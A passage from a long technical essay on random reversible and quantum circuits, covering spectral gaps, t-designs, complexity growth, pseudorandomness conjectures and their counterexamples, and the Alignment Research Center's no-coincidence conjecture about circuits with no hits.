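| Multiplicative error | every list of outputs has nearly the right probability, as a ratio | every outcome has nearly the right probability, as a ratio |

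A gap of γ gives multiplicative error ε after (1.39nt + ln(1/ε))/γ steps. The factor 1.39 is twice the 0.69 in the formula for reversible circuits, because the moment operator contains both U and Ū.

### Spectral gaps that do not shrink with t

Harrow and Low proved in 2009 that the gap is at least of order 1/n for t = 2. Nobody knew whether random quantum circuits were t-designs for any t above 3 until *Local random quantum circuits are approximate polynomial-designs* (Brandão, Harrow and Horodecki, 2012) proved that the gap is at least about 1/(n × t^9.5). With this bound, the number of gates needed for an approximate t-design grows as n² times roughly t^10.

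The powers of t come from the method, which first bounds the gap for a block of about log t qubits and then extends the bound to the whole circuit. The block's bound shrinks exponentially with its size, so at about log t qubits it is a power of t. Haferkamp used a better estimate for the block, about 4^(−m) for m qubits, which is t^(−4) when m = 2 log₂ t. This raised the lower bound on the gap to about 1/(n × t^4).

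Chen and colleagues removed the powers of t by adapting a recipe from Metger, Poremba, Sinha and Yuen for imitating a Haar-random unitary. The recipe applies a random Clifford unitary, gives each amplitude a random sign, and then permutes the amplitudes at random. Its additive error is small when t is well below 2^(n/2). A small additive error guarantees a large gap if each unitary is as likely as its inverse, but not in general. Chen and colleagues therefore made the recipe symmetrical, with the signs in the middle and a random permutation and Clifford unitary on each side.

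They then replaced each ingredient with short circuits, using random quantum circuits for the Clifford unitaries and random reversible circuits for the permutations. The quantum proof uses the reversible gap of order 1/n³, which holds for every k, to replace the permutations.

The signs were harder to randomize, because sign changes all commute and no small set of commuting steps mixes quickly. The solution was to apply a random permutation, flip the sign of the amplitude of every basis state whose first bit is 1, and undo the permutation. This flips the signs of a random half of the amplitudes.

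This gives a gap of order 1/n³ for t up to about 2^(n/2). A further argument about overlapping blocks raises the gap to order 1/n, apart from powers of log t, for t up to about 2^(2n/5).

In July 2026, Baer and Haah removed the logarithms and the limit on t. For gates on random pairs of qubits, they proved a gap of order 1/n for every t. Their main step uses a method Knabe introduced in 1988 to turn a calculation on three qubits into a bound for any number of qubits.

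Arrange the qubits in a line, and let A_i be the moment operator of a random gate on qubits i and i + 1. It is a projector, and so is Π_i = 1 − A_i. Let H be the sum of all the Π_i. The gap for a gate on a random neighbouring pair is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of H divided by n − 1. Since Π_i² = Π_i,

H² = H + Σ (Π_i Π_(i+1) + Π_(i+1) Π_i) + terms from pairs that share no qubit.

Gates that share no qubit commute, so the last terms cannot be negative. Suppose the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of Π_i + Π_(i+1), which involves only three qubits, is δ. Then each term in the middle sum is at least (δ − 1)(Π_i + Π_(i+1)), and adding these up gives

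H² ≥ (2δ − 1)H.

Every non-zero eigenvalue of H is therefore at least 2δ − 1 for any number of qubits. The method works only if δ is above ½. For Haar-random gates, numerical work by Haferkamp and Hunter-Jones suggests that δ is exactly ½, which would make the bound zero.

Baer and Haah avoided this problem by analysing two other random walks. The first uses random Clifford gates, for which they calculated δ = 3/5, so the eigenvalues are at least 1/5. The second uses Pauli operators, which are products of the standard one-qubit matrices X, Y and Z on some or all of the qubits. Each step picks a Pauli operator at random and applies the rotation it generates, through a random angle. Two Pauli operators that do not commute form a triple with their product, and this triple behaves like the three axes of ordinary space. A version of Knabe's argument that sums over all these triples gives a gap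 above 1/16.

A random Pauli rotation amounts to applying a random Clifford unitary, rotating one qubit, and then applying the inverse of the Clifford unitary. Baer and Haah replaced the two Clifford unitaries with independent brickwork circuits of Clifford gates, whose depth does not depend on n. The resulting gap is above 1/32. Replacing each Clifford gate with a Haar-random gate on the same two qubits cannot reduce the gap, and the result is essentially a random brickwork circuit.

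The bound they obtained for two brickwork layers is only 2^(−53). *Spectral gaps and slow modes of Pauli rotations and random quantum circuits* (Dong and Fan, September 2026) raised it to 1/40. For 100 qubits, t = 4 and an error of 1%, the conversion formula then requires about 45,000 layers instead of 10^19. The exact gap is still unknown.

Specially designed quantum circuits can be much shallower. Chen and colleagues mention a construction by Schuster, Haferkamp and Huang that gives designs with multiplicative error on a line, in depth that grows only as log n for fixed t. Changing the first input bit and watching the last output bit rules out reversible circuits with fewer than about n/2 layers, but this test fails on quantum circuits. Measuring the last qubit after a Haar-random unitary gives 0 or 1 with almost equal probability for every input, and a shallow circuit can produce the same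 effect by entangling that qubit with a few neighbours.

### Why most long random circuits have no much shorter equivalent

In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that most Boolean functions need exponentially large circuits, because there are too few small circuits to compute them all. The same argument doesn't immediately apply to random circuits, since many sequences of gates might compute the same few functions, but approximate k-wise independence rules out that possibility.

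Let g be the permutation that a random reversible circuit computes, and suppose its outputs on any k inputs have multiplicative error ε. Fix k inputs, and let M be the number of possible lists of outputs, about 2^(nk). For g to equal a particular permutation σ, it must at least agree with σ on those inputs, so

Pr[g = σ] ≤ (1 + ε)/M.

If there are b choices for each gate, at most b^R permutations have circuits of R gates or fewer. Adding up their probabilities gives

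Pr[g has a circuit with at most R gates] ≤ (1 + ε) b^R / M.

This is tiny unless R is close to log M / log b, or roughly nk/log n.

On 1,000 wires, b is about 6.7 × 10^12, or 2^42.6. With k = 1,000, M is about 2^1,000,000, while circuits of at most 23,000 gates compute fewer than 2^980,000 permutations. So if a random circuit is 1,000-wise independent with a multiplicative error below 1, the probability that some circuit of at most 23,000 gates computes the same permutation is below 1 in 10^6,000.

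Closeness to within ε in statistical distance also suffices, but the probability of failure is then at most b^R/M + ε. This means that Gretta and colleagues' bound of about nk log(1/ε) gates also applies. For 1,000-wise independence with an error of 1%, it comes to about 4.6 million gates, compared with a billion for Chen and colleagues' bound, leaving out constants and logarithms. Even with the smaller figure, the argument does not rule out shortening the circuit by a factor of about 200.

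Some shortening is possible, because two gates in a row that act on the same three wires can be merged into one. In a random circuit on 30 wires, the next gate to touch any of a given gate's wires has a 1 in 1,135 chance of acting on exactly the same three. A circuit of 1,000 gates would lose about one gate this way.

The argument needs two changes for quantum circuits because their gates vary continuously. First, the complexity of a unitary has to be defined as the number of gates needed to approximate it within a fixed error δ. Rounding each gate in a circuit of R gates to one of about (R/δ)^16 standard gates, up to constants, keeps the added error small enough and leaves a finite number of circuits to count.

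Second, the probability of landing near a given unitary V has to replace the probability of landing exactly on it. The squared overlap |tr(V†U)/2^n|², where V† is the inverse of V, is at least 1 − δ² when U is within δ of V. For a Haar-random U, the average of its t-th power is at most t!/4^(nt). By Markov's inequality, a t-design with multiplicative error ε satisfies

Pr[U is within δ of V] ≤ (1 + ε) × t! / (4^(nt) × (1 − δ²)^t).

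High moments matter because they make the bound much smaller. For an exact design on 50 qubits with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 8 in 10^31 for t = 1 and about 4 in 10^295 for t = 10. Multiplying the bound by the number of rounded circuits shows that most unitaries from the design need at least about nt/log(nt) gates.

### How long complexity keeps growing

While studying black holes, Brown and Susskind conjectured that the complexity of a random quantum circuit grows in proportion to its length for an exponentially long time. Haferkamp, Faist and colleagues proved this in 2022 for exact complexity, up to factors polynomial in n. They showed that adding gates keeps increasing the dimension of the set of unitaries a circuit can reach. Shorter circuits have too few parameters to fill that set, so they almost surely cannot produce a unitary picked at random from it. But this argument does not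 rule out a short circuit that approximates the unitary extremely closely.

When a fixed error is allowed, a better bound on the spectral gap gives a better bound on complexity. The gap proved by Brandão and colleagues shows that complexity grows only as the 11th root of the number of gates, and Haferkamp's improves this to about the fifth root. Chen and colleagues were the first to prove linear growth. Their quantum bound holds even for circuits that only have to produce the right state from the all-zeros input. They also proved the reversible analogue, where no approximation is needed.

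The table gives lower bounds, without constant factors, that hold for most random circuits of L gates.

| Result | Type of circuit | Gates in the shortest equivalent | Range of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | reversible | L/(n³ log n) | up to about 2^n |
| Chen and colleagues | quantum | L/n⁴ | up to about 2^(n/2) |
| Baer and Haah | quantum | L/(n log(nL)) | up to 4^(cn), for any fixed c < 1 |
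| Li | quantum | L/log L | up to about 4^n |

The last bound comes from *One Gate at a Time* (Li, September 2026). The circuit itself has L gates, so the bound is within a factor of order log L of the largest possible value.

Li studied how the finished unitary U changes when one of its gates changes slightly, rather than using designs with large t. Changing a gate moves U in a direction that depends on the gate, and in a random circuit many of these directions are nearly perpendicular. For a fixed unitary V, let f be the real part of tr(V†U)/2^n, which equals 1 when U = V.

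If all the gates fluctuate at random, f drifts towards zero at a rate proportional to L, while the random changes to f stay bounded because the directions are spread out. Its typical size is therefore about 1/√L. For random Pauli rotations with L up to about 2^n/16, the probability that f exceeds ½ falls exponentially in L. Circuits of two-qubit gates are harder to analyse because their directions are less random. Li credits ChatGPT with the final form of the procedure for selecting suitable gates.

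Fast mixing is one way to prove that random circuits are incompressible, but it isn't necessary. Li also gives an example in which complexity grows quickly although mixing is extremely slow. Kac's random walk rotates two randomly chosen coordinates of a 2^n-dimensional space at each step. Its gap is only of order 2^(−n), so the gap argument gives no growing bound until the number of steps is exponential in n. But while the number of steps is well below 2^n, most of the affected coordinates have taken part in only one rotation. The entries of the final matrix for those coordinates therefore encode many independent random angles, which a much shorter circuit could hardly reproduce.

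### Random circuits are hard to shorten but easy to describe

A circuit with no much shorter equivalent can still be easy to describe statistically. Consider a random reversible circuit on 1,000 wires that is 2-wise independent with a multiplicative error of one in a million. The fraction of inputs for which it leaves the first bit unchanged is almost exactly half on average over such circuits, and 2-wise independence limits the variance to about 7.5 in 10 million. By Chebyshev's inequality, the fraction is between 49% and 51% for more than 99% of these circuits. We can predict this from how the circuit was drawn, without examining its gates.

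By contrast, predicting the output for one particular input generally requires knowing the gates. If explaining a circuit meant finding a much smaller one that computes the same function, most long random circuits would have no explanation, even though their overall behaviour is what one would expect. The Alignment Research Center's conjecture requires only a reason for one surprising property.

An incompressible circuit can have such a reason. By the same counting argument, a long random circuit on wires 2 to 1,000 almost never has a much shorter equivalent, yet it always preserves the first bit because no gate touches wire 1. Conversely, a circuit followed by its inverse, then disguised, is equivalent to an empty circuit, but this may be very hard to discover.

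The growth theorems also allow exceptions, which could include circuits with surprising properties. In Chen and colleagues' reversible theorem, the probability of an exception is at most 2^(−cL/n³) for some constant c. A random circuit of L gates leaves the first wire untouched with probability about e^(−3L/n), which is much smaller than this bound when n is large. The theorem therefore leaves open whether circuits that preserve their first bit, for this or any other reason, have much shorter equivalents.

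## Why passing statistical tests is not pseudorandomness

The mixing theorems protect against an observer who sees only k outputs but has unlimited time to analyze them. A real codebreaker has limited computing power but can usually obtain far more outputs. Even if a circuit looks random to anyone with four outputs, a codebreaker with a laptop and a few hundred outputs may still be able to distinguish it from a random permutation.

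*Simple constructions of linear-depth t-designs* (2024) describes two ways to imitate a random function efficiently, t-wise independence and pseudorandomness. A polynomial with t random coefficients from a finite field is t-wise independent but not pseudorandom. Its values at any t points are uniform and independent, so no test on t values can distinguish it from a random function. But t values also determine all the coefficients, so after t queries anyone can work out the polynomial and predict every other value.

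### The distinguishing game

Cryptographers define a pseudorandom permutation by a game. A referee secretly draws either a random circuit or a uniformly random permutation. An algorithm A submits inputs, receives the outputs, and then accepts or rejects. Its advantage is

|Pr[A accepts a random circuit] − Pr[A accepts a random permutation]|.

If A has to choose k inputs in advance but has unlimited time, its maximum advantage is the statistical distance in the definition of approximate k-wise independence. The definition of a pseudorandom permutation lets A choose each input after seeing the earlier outputs. A's running time, and therefore its number of queries, can be any polynomial in n. Its advantage must be negligible, meaning that for every constant c it is below 1/n^c for all sufficiently large n.

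A permutation can be pseudorandom without being even 2-wise independent. AES, the standard cipher that Gay and colleagues give as a practical stand-in for a pseudorandom permutation, can use a 128-bit key to permute 128-bit strings. There are 2^128 keys but nearly 2^256 possible pairs of outputs, so the statistical distance from 2-wise independence is almost 1. Exploiting this difference would mean searching an enormous number of keys, and nobody knows a fast way to tell AES from a random permutation.

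k-wise independence would guarantee pseudorandomness if k grew faster than every polynomial in n and the error were negligible even against an observer who chooses each input after seeing the earlier outputs. Gay and colleagues point out that such permutations need more than polynomially many gates, so this approach cannot produce an efficient cipher.

The classic way to build a pseudorandom permutation starts from a pseudorandom function f, which need not be invertible. A Feistel round splits the input into halves L and R and outputs R followed by the exclusive-or of L and f(R). Anyone who can compute f can undo the round. Luby and Rackoff proved that four rounds with independent pseudorandom functions give a pseudorandom permutation. Naor and Reingold's *On the Construction of Pseudorandom Permutations* shows that two rounds are enough if a pairwise independent permutation comes before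 them and another comes after. Limited independence can therefore replace two of the four rounds, but the security still depends on the pseudorandom functions in the other two.

A pseudorandom unitary is the quantum counterpart. A quantum computer can run it efficiently, but no polynomial-time quantum algorithm that applies it to states of its choice can tell it from a Haar-random unitary with more than a negligible advantage. Ma and Huang, in *How to Construct Random Unitaries*, proved that pseudorandom unitaries exist if there are functions that are easy to compute but that quantum computers cannot efficiently invert. This holds even if the algorithm can also run the unitary backwards. Some experiments in black hole physics use a unitary's complex conjugate and transpose, so *Strong random unitaries and fast scrambling* (2025) introduces a stronger definition that also allows queries to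 these.

### Gowers's conjecture

Feistel ciphers are carefully designed, but Gowers's conjecture is that a random reversible circuit with some polynomial number of gates is also a pseudorandom permutation. Canetti, Chamon and colleagues note in *Towards general-purpose program obfuscation via local mixing* that the conjecture is only implicit in Gowers's 1996 paper and that a later survey by Barak made it explicit.

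Canetti and colleagues cite physical arguments that about n gates are enough for pseudorandomness, ignoring powers of log n, but those powers matter. On 1,000 wires, n ln n is about 6,900 gates, and a random circuit of that size leaves the first wire untouched with probability about one in a billion. In general, c × n ln n gates leave it untouched with probability about 1/n^(3c). This is not negligible for any constant c, so an algorithm that checks whether the first bit has changed would have a small but non-negligible advantage. Random circuits therefore need more than any constant multiple of n log n gates to be pseudorandom.

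Proving the conjecture would also prove that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute, but given its value on a random input, no polynomial-time algorithm can find an input with that value except with negligible probability. To get one from random circuits, fix q distinct strings x₁, …, x_q, and let F map the description of an m-gate circuit C to its outputs on those strings:

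F(C) = (C(x₁), …, C(x_q)).

If a fast algorithm could invert F with a non-negligible probability, one could use it to win the distinguishing game:

1. Query the unknown permutation on x₁, …, x_q.
2. Give the outputs to the inverter, which proposes a circuit.
3. Run that circuit on the same strings, and accept if the outputs match.

This test succeeds as often as the inverter does when the permutation comes from a random circuit. If the permutation is uniformly random and q is large enough, probably no m-gate circuit matches, because there are too few of them. With 10,000 gates on 100 wires and 3,300 inputs, the chance that any such circuit matches is less than 2^(−3,900). An inverter would therefore distinguish the two kinds of permutation with non-negligible advantage, which Gowers's conjecture rules out.

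If P were equal to NP, F would be easy to invert. Deciding whether some circuit whose description begins with certain bits produces the given outputs is an NP problem, because the circuit itself is a certificate. By solving a series of such problems, one can find a suitable description bit by bit. A proof of Gowers's conjecture would therefore also prove that P differs from NP.

This argument does not apply to the quantum version of the conjecture, that long random quantum circuits are pseudorandom unitaries. These circuits output quantum states rather than strings of bits, so finding a matching circuit is no longer an NP problem. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba point to evidence that pseudorandom unitaries could exist even if one-way functions did not.

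### Why four looked like enough

In 2004 Hoory, Magen, Myers and Rackoff conjectured that if a sequence of polynomially many independent, local random steps is approximately 4-wise independent, with an exponentially small error, then it is a pseudorandom permutation. The mixing theorems would then have proved security. Gay and colleagues observe that, combined with this conjecture, their theorem for k = 4 would have implied that random circuits on a square grid are pseudorandom at a depth of only about √n.

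The steps have to be local because it is easy to hide a flaw in a permutation designed as a whole. Take a uniformly random permutation g, and let y be its output on the all-zeros string. Now swap two of its outputs so that y maps back to all zeros. Any k inputs chosen in advance are unlikely to include either of the two strings whose outputs changed, so the statistical distance from k-wise independence is at most about 2k/2^n. For a million inputs on 100 wires, this distance is less than 2 in 10^24. But two queries reveal the flaw, because submitting the all-zeros string and then submitting its output returns all zeros. The hope behind the conjecture was that simple local steps would prevent such flaws.

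Three-wise independence does not guarantee pseudorandomness, even for permutations built from local gates. Long circuits of random two-wire gates are almost exactly 3-wise independent, but they compute affine permutations. An algorithm can therefore distinguish them from random permutations by querying four distinct inputs whose exclusive-or is zero and checking whether the exclusive-or of the outputs is also zero.

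Group theory gave a reason to think that nothing similar could happen with four inputs. A group of permutations is 4-transitive if, for any two lists of four distinct items, some permutation in the group takes the first list to the second. The affine permutations are 3-transitive but not 4-transitive. The classification of finite simple groups implies that the only 4-transitive groups, apart from those containing every even permutation, are the four Mathieu groups, which act on 11, 12, 23 and 24 items, none of which is a power of two. Local steps that can take any four distinct n-bit strings to any other four must therefore generate all the even permutations, unlike two-wire gates, which generate only a smaller group.

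In February 2025, Gay and colleagues wrote that every known efficient attack on block ciphers failed once the cipher was approximately 4-wise independent.

The group theory argument is weak because it describes where a random walk can eventually go, and getting there may take exponentially many steps. After polynomially many steps, an efficient test may still find traces of a smaller group. For example, suppose a circuit on 100 wires contains 40 Toffoli gates, with enough random two-wire gates before, between and after them that each stretch acts as a random affine permutation. Four inputs whose exclusive-or is zero are the hardest to randomise. The two-wire gates keep the exclusive-or at zero. Each Toffoli gate makes it non-zero with probability 3/8, and after that it almost never returns to zero. The chance that it is still zero at the end is (5/8)^40, or about 7 in a billion, so the circuit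 is 4-wise independent to within roughly that error.

Yet 200 queries are enough to distinguish the circuit from a random permutation. Each Toffoli gate flips at most one wire, and the two-wire gates after it spread that flip to a fixed set of output wires. So for any four inputs whose exclusive-or is zero, the exclusive-or of the outputs is a combination of the same 40 patterns, one for each Toffoli gate. Fifty such groups of inputs give 50 of these combinations. Because there are only 40 patterns, some set of the combinations must have an exclusive-or of zero, and Gaussian elimination finds one quickly. With a random permutation, the probability that any such set exists is about 1 in 10^15.

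Each extra Toffoli gate multiplies the 4-wise error by 5/8 but adds only four queries to the test. The test works only when there are fewer Toffoli gates than wires, so the error stays above (5/8)^n. This error is too large to refute the conjecture of Gay and colleagues, which they state with an error of e^(−n).

Dujmovic, Pelecanos and Tessaro (2025) refuted the conjecture in *When Simple Permutations Mix Poorly*. They gave an explicit local random permutation that becomes 4-wise independent when repeated with independent choices, but does not become pseudorandom. They extended the counterexample to k-wise independence for every constant k, so the conjecture also fails if four is replaced with a larger constant.

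Their steps are local in that each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits, although a single step may change every wire. The construction also relies on a counter, as Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba mention. A counter stored on some of the wires can make identical steps act differently as the computation proceeds. Gowers's random three-wire gates have no such counter, so the construction does not refute his conjecture, but 4-wise independence is no longer good evidence for it.

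### Clifford circuits with rare rotations

Quantum circuits have a similar apparent threshold at t = 4. The Clifford unitaries form an exact 3-design, yet they are easy to distinguish from random unitaries. No finite group of unitaries is an exact 4-design in three or more dimensions, so it seemed plausible that any local process matching four moments must be complicated enough to be pseudorandom.

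Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba disproved this in October 2026 with a process that acts on only one or two qubits at a time. They place n qubits in a ring and, at almost every step, apply a random Clifford gate to a random neighbouring pair. About once every n² steps, up to a constant factor that depends on t, they instead rotate the first qubit about its Z axis by a random angle. After about n² log² n steps, including around 3 log² n rotations, the process gives an approximate t-design for any fixed t. The error falls faster than any power of 1/n, even when experimenters choose each query after seeing earlier results.

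So few rotations are enough because the Clifford gates do most of the work. For large n, averaging over Clifford unitaries leaves a space of

(2⁰ + 1)(2¹ + 1) … (2^(t−2) + 1)

dimensions unchanged in the t-th moment, whereas averaging over Haar-random unitaries leaves t! dimensions unchanged. For t = 3, both numbers are 6. For t = 4, they are 30 and 24, so the rotations have to remove only six dimensions' worth of structure. The long run of Clifford gates between rotations makes everything else negligible, and each rotation reduces what remains by at least a constant factor.

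The usual conversion from a spectral gap to an error bound would not work here because it can lose a factor of 2^(2nt), and making up for this would take so many rotations that the circuit might no longer be detectable. The proof avoids the loss by expressing the experimenter's advantage as a sum of a fixed number of decaying exponentials, plus a negligible remainder. The first few values of this sum cannot be large because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the paper proves a lemma showing that all later values must then decay, whatever the coefficients are. The paper credits ChatGPT Astra in particular for helping to formulate and prove this lemma.

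The test that distinguishes the circuit uses stabilizers, which are Pauli operators that leave a state unchanged up to sign. The all-zeros state has n independent stabilizers, one Z for each qubit. A Clifford gate turns each stabilizer into a stabilizer of the new state, so the number of independent stabilizers stays the same. A rotation about Z preserves every stabilizer that commutes with it, so it removes at most one independent stabilizer. After h rotations, at least n − h remain, whereas a Haar-random state almost certainly has none.

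To find a stabilizer, the algorithm prepares many copies of the circuit's output on the all-zeros input. It measures most of them in groups of four and uses linear algebra to find a Pauli operator that commutes with all the results. It then measures that operator on two fresh copies. The two outcomes match if the operator is a stabilizer, but they match only about half the time if the state is Haar-random.

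The test uses 12h + 10 copies. It accepts with probability at least 5/8 if there are no more than h rotations, and with probability barely above 1/2 for a Haar-random unitary. The proof allows up to 6 log² n rotations, which on 1,000 qubits means 288 rotations and 3,466 copies. Repeating the test makes the answer as reliable as needed.

### Matching polynomially many moments

The Clifford example matches only a fixed number of moments, however many qubits there are. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba's second construction, a quantum analogue of the random polynomial, can match a number of moments t that grows as any polynomial in the number of qubits n. It can still be detected with a number of queries proportional to nt.

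Let |+⟩ be the state in which all 2^n amplitudes are equal. The construction first applies a circuit B that leaves |+⟩ unchanged but thoroughly scrambles all the states perpendicular to it. It then applies an operation F that changes the sign of the amplitude of each string x for which the bit f(x) is 1. This bit is computed by evaluating a random polynomial with 2t coefficients over the field of 2^n elements at x and reducing the result to one bit. The signs on any 2t strings are independent and uniform, but the whole pattern depends on only 2nt random bits.

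If B is idealised as perfectly random on the perpendicular states, the experimenter's advantage after t queries is at most 2t(t − 1)/2^n. For n = 100 qubits and t = 100, this is less than 2 in 10^26. Replacing B with an actual circuit of polynomial depth adds an error, which can be made as small as desired by adding more gates.

Anyone who keeps applying the unitary to |+⟩ can still learn f. B has no effect on this input, so each query produces the same state, with signs given by f. Measuring all but one suitably chosen qubit leaves an equal superposition of two random strings x and y. Measuring the last qubit then shows whether their signs agree. This gives the exclusive-or of f(x) and f(y), and so a linear equation in the 2nt hidden bits.

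A set of hidden bits that produces a different state satisfies each equation with probability at most 5/8. About 3nt equations are therefore enough to rule out every such set, and Gaussian elimination finds a correct one. With 100 qubits and t = 100, this takes roughly 30,000 queries. Predictions for fresh copies are then always right, whereas for a Haar-random unitary they would be right only about half the time.

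This result also matters to physicists who use designs to model scrambling, the process by which information in a few particles spreads until no local measurement can recover it. Liu, Lloyd, Zhu and Zhu had shown earlier that certain measures of entanglement reach their maximum when t is of order n, which is called maximal scrambling. On the strictest of these measures, Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba's construction can come within 8 bits of the maximum of n on average, yet about n² queries still distinguish it from Haar randomness.

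### A new threshold at order n

Of the two quantum counterexamples, the Clifford walk uses local steps but matches only a fixed number of moments, while the sign construction matches many moments using specially designed global operations. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba therefore conjecture that if polynomially many independent local gates from the same distribution form an approximate t-design, with t of order n and negligible error, then they form a pseudorandom unitary. A theorem of Brandão, Harrow and Horodecki already gives designs of that order in polynomial depth, so the new conjecture would imply the quantum version of Gowers's conjecture.

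The tests described above give some reason to expect a threshold of order n. The stabilizer test works for at most n − 2 rotations, so it needs fewer than 12n queries. A design with t = 12n and negligible error would defeat it, because no test with t queries can have more than a negligible advantage against such a design. The test for circuits with a few Toffoli gates never needs many more than 4n queries, so it would fail against circuits that were approximately k-wise independent for k somewhat larger than 4n. But this evidence covers only tests for nearly Clifford or nearly affine circuits, and a local process might have some other structure that takes n² queries to find. The four-wise conjecture also seemed plausible for two decades before it was refuted.

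Designs are also not necessary for pseudorandomness. Dujmovic, Haferkamp and Poremba cite concurrent work by Raza, Eisert and Fefferman, who found that a much weaker property is enough to construct pseudorandom unitaries if the algorithm testing them chooses all its queries in advance.

### Having the gates

Anyone trying to explain a circuit has its full list of gates, unlike the algorithm in the distinguishing game, and having that list can make a hard problem trivial. In the examples above, counting the Toffoli gates or the rotations reveals the structure that the algorithm had to look for through queries, and the description of F contains the coefficients of its polynomial.

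Even a large part of the gate list can be useless without the rest. Canetti and colleagues consider an algorithm that can query a long random circuit and receives a gate list with a sufficiently long stretch removed. The list comes either from that circuit or from an unrelated random one. If Gowers's conjecture holds, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell which, because the missing stretch acts as a pseudorandom permutation and hides the connection between the remaining gates and the circuit's outputs. With the complete list, an algorithm can almost always tell from a single query, by running the listed circuit on the same input and comparing the outputs.

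Even with the complete list of gates, some questions about a circuit are hard to answer, as Jordan's theorem on equivalent circuits illustrates. Canetti and colleagues use the difficulty of recognising what a circuit does from its gates to obfuscate programs, that is, to disguise them without changing their function. Gowers's conjecture alone would not be enough for this, so they add assumptions about observers who have the full circuit.

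Gowers's conjecture is also a statement about typical circuits. If only one random circuit in 2^1,000 has some surprising property, an algorithm that recognised the property perfectly would gain an advantage of at most about 2^(−1,000). The conjecture could therefore be true even if the property were easy to detect in every circuit that had it. For example, if a circuit always preserves its first bit, 20 random queries will reveal the pattern, since a random permutation would preserve the bit on all 20 only about once in a million attempts. But one has to examine the gates to learn why the bit is preserved and whether it will be preserved on the remaining inputs.

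## When a circuit's behaviour is too unlikely to be chance

The belief that surprising behaviour has a reason comes from ordinary mathematics. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Gowers (2023) asked why mathematicians feel sure of things nobody has proved. One of his examples is the digits of π. A number is normal if every sequence of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would among random digits, so that one digit in ten is a 3 and the sequence 137 begins at one place in a thousand. Nobody has proved that π is normal, or even that its digits are not all 0s and 1s from some point on.

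Gowers nevertheless believes that π is normal, because a bias in the digits would need an explanation, and almost every explanation he can imagine would produce a bias that showed clearly within the first million digits. The 62.8 trillion digits known when he wrote show no sign of bias.

The first of these steps is an instance of what he calls the no-coincidence principle, that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, e^(π√163) is 262,537,412,640,768,743.99999999999925…, which is within a million millionth of a whole number. Number theorists can explain this by writing it as a series that begins with the whole number 640,320^3 + 744 and continues with terms that are all extremely small.

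Gowers adds that greater coincidences tend to be easier to explain. He limits the principle to natural statements. Without a limit of this kind, one could copy out any twenty digits of π and claim that those exact digits were too unlikely to be chance.

### Reasons that are not proofs

An explanation for a coincidence can be weaker than a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) examines heuristic arguments, which mathematicians use all the time. These arguments rely mainly on the default guess that two events are independent when nothing is known about how they are related, so that their probabilities can be multiplied.

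Some pairs of primes differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x being prime is independent of x + 2 being prime, both are prime with probability about 1/(ln N)^2, so there should be about N/(ln N)^2 such pairs up to N, and infinitely many in total. Unlike extrapolation from a sample, this estimate doesn't require counting any pairs.

The estimate can change when someone notices a connection. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is odd too and so twice as likely to be prime. Together with the other known connections, this raises the estimate by about 30%. A connection can also invalidate the estimate. By the same argument, there should be infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one number in each such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair.

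Christiano and colleagues want a program, which they call a heuristic estimator, that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of heuristic arguments and returns a best guess of the quantity. They list six properties a sensible estimator should have. For instance, its guesses should add up correctly, and an irrelevant argument should not change them. They knew of no estimator that had all six. They also expect that a valid argument would sometimes move even a good estimator's guess further from the truth, because a connection that raises the estimate may be found before another that lowers it.

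One of their examples, which is similar to the question about circuits, is whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output all zeros. SHA-256 is a standard function for scrambling data, and its outputs have 256 bits. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each of the 2^256 inputs has a 1 in 2^256 chance of giving all zeros, and the probability that none of them does is about 1/e, or 37%. It would therefore be unsurprising if no input worked, and this would need no explanation.

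### The conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's conjecture concerns a similar question: whether a reversible circuit C with 3n wires has any input ending in n zeros whose output also ends in n zeros. We call such an input a hit. The circuit has property P if it has no hits, which would be astonishing.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, the verifier, which receives a reversible circuit C on 3n wires and an advice string, and for which two things are true:

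- For every C with property P, V accepts C with some advice string whose length is polynomial in the size of C.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, no such advice string exists.

The random circuits follow the model described earlier. Each circuit has n^2 layers, and each layer applies random bijections to n random groups of three wires, for n^3 gates in all. The center expects the choice of distribution to matter little as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix well.

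The first condition applies to every reversible circuit with property P, however carefully designed, while the second only limits how often V can accept a typical circuit. V may also accept a circuit that lacks P. The advice serves as a heuristic argument, and V checks whether the argument is good enough. The center suspects that advice of nearly linear length would be enough.

The conjecture has to be read as a claim about large n, because it fails at n = 1. In that case the random circuit is a single gate on three wires, and it has property P with probability 4! × 4!/8! = 1/70, or about 1.4%. V has to accept every circuit with property P, so it exceeds the 1% limit.

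### The naive estimate

To see why property P would be surprising, suppose that the circuit computes a uniformly random permutation. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros, and each has a 2^(−n) chance of being a hit. If these chances are independent, the probability of no hits is

(1 − 2^(−n))^(2^(2n)) ≈ e^(−2^n).

For n = 10, this is about 1 in 10^445. The chances are not quite independent, because two inputs cannot share an output, but this hardly changes the result, since an exact count of permutations gives about e^(−2^n − 1).

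The assumption that does matter is that a short circuit behaves like a uniformly random permutation. The center acknowledges that the true probability must be much higher, since some short circuits have property P and there are too few short circuits for any one of them to have a probability as small as e^(−2^n) when n is large. For example, the circuit that negates every bit has property P because it turns the n final zeros into ones. The center does not estimate the true probability. The bounds that follow are not in its post, but they take only short calculations.

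One way for a random circuit to negate every bit is for all n gates in the first layer to negate their three wires and for every later gate to do nothing. Each gate is the required one with probability 1/8!, so

Pr[P] ≥ (8!)^(−n^3) ≈ e^(−10.6n^3).

Since 2^n eventually outgrows any power of n, this must overtake the naive estimate, and it does so from n = 16 onwards.

A less wasteful example gives a much better bound. Property P holds if the circuit always flips just one of the last n wires, whatever happens to the others. In each layer, exactly one gate acts on that wire. Of the 40,320 possible bijections, 4! × 4! = 576 leave the wire's bit unchanged for all inputs and another 576 always flip it, so the gate does one or the other with probability 1/35. If this happens in all n^2 layers, the number of flips is odd half the time. Therefore

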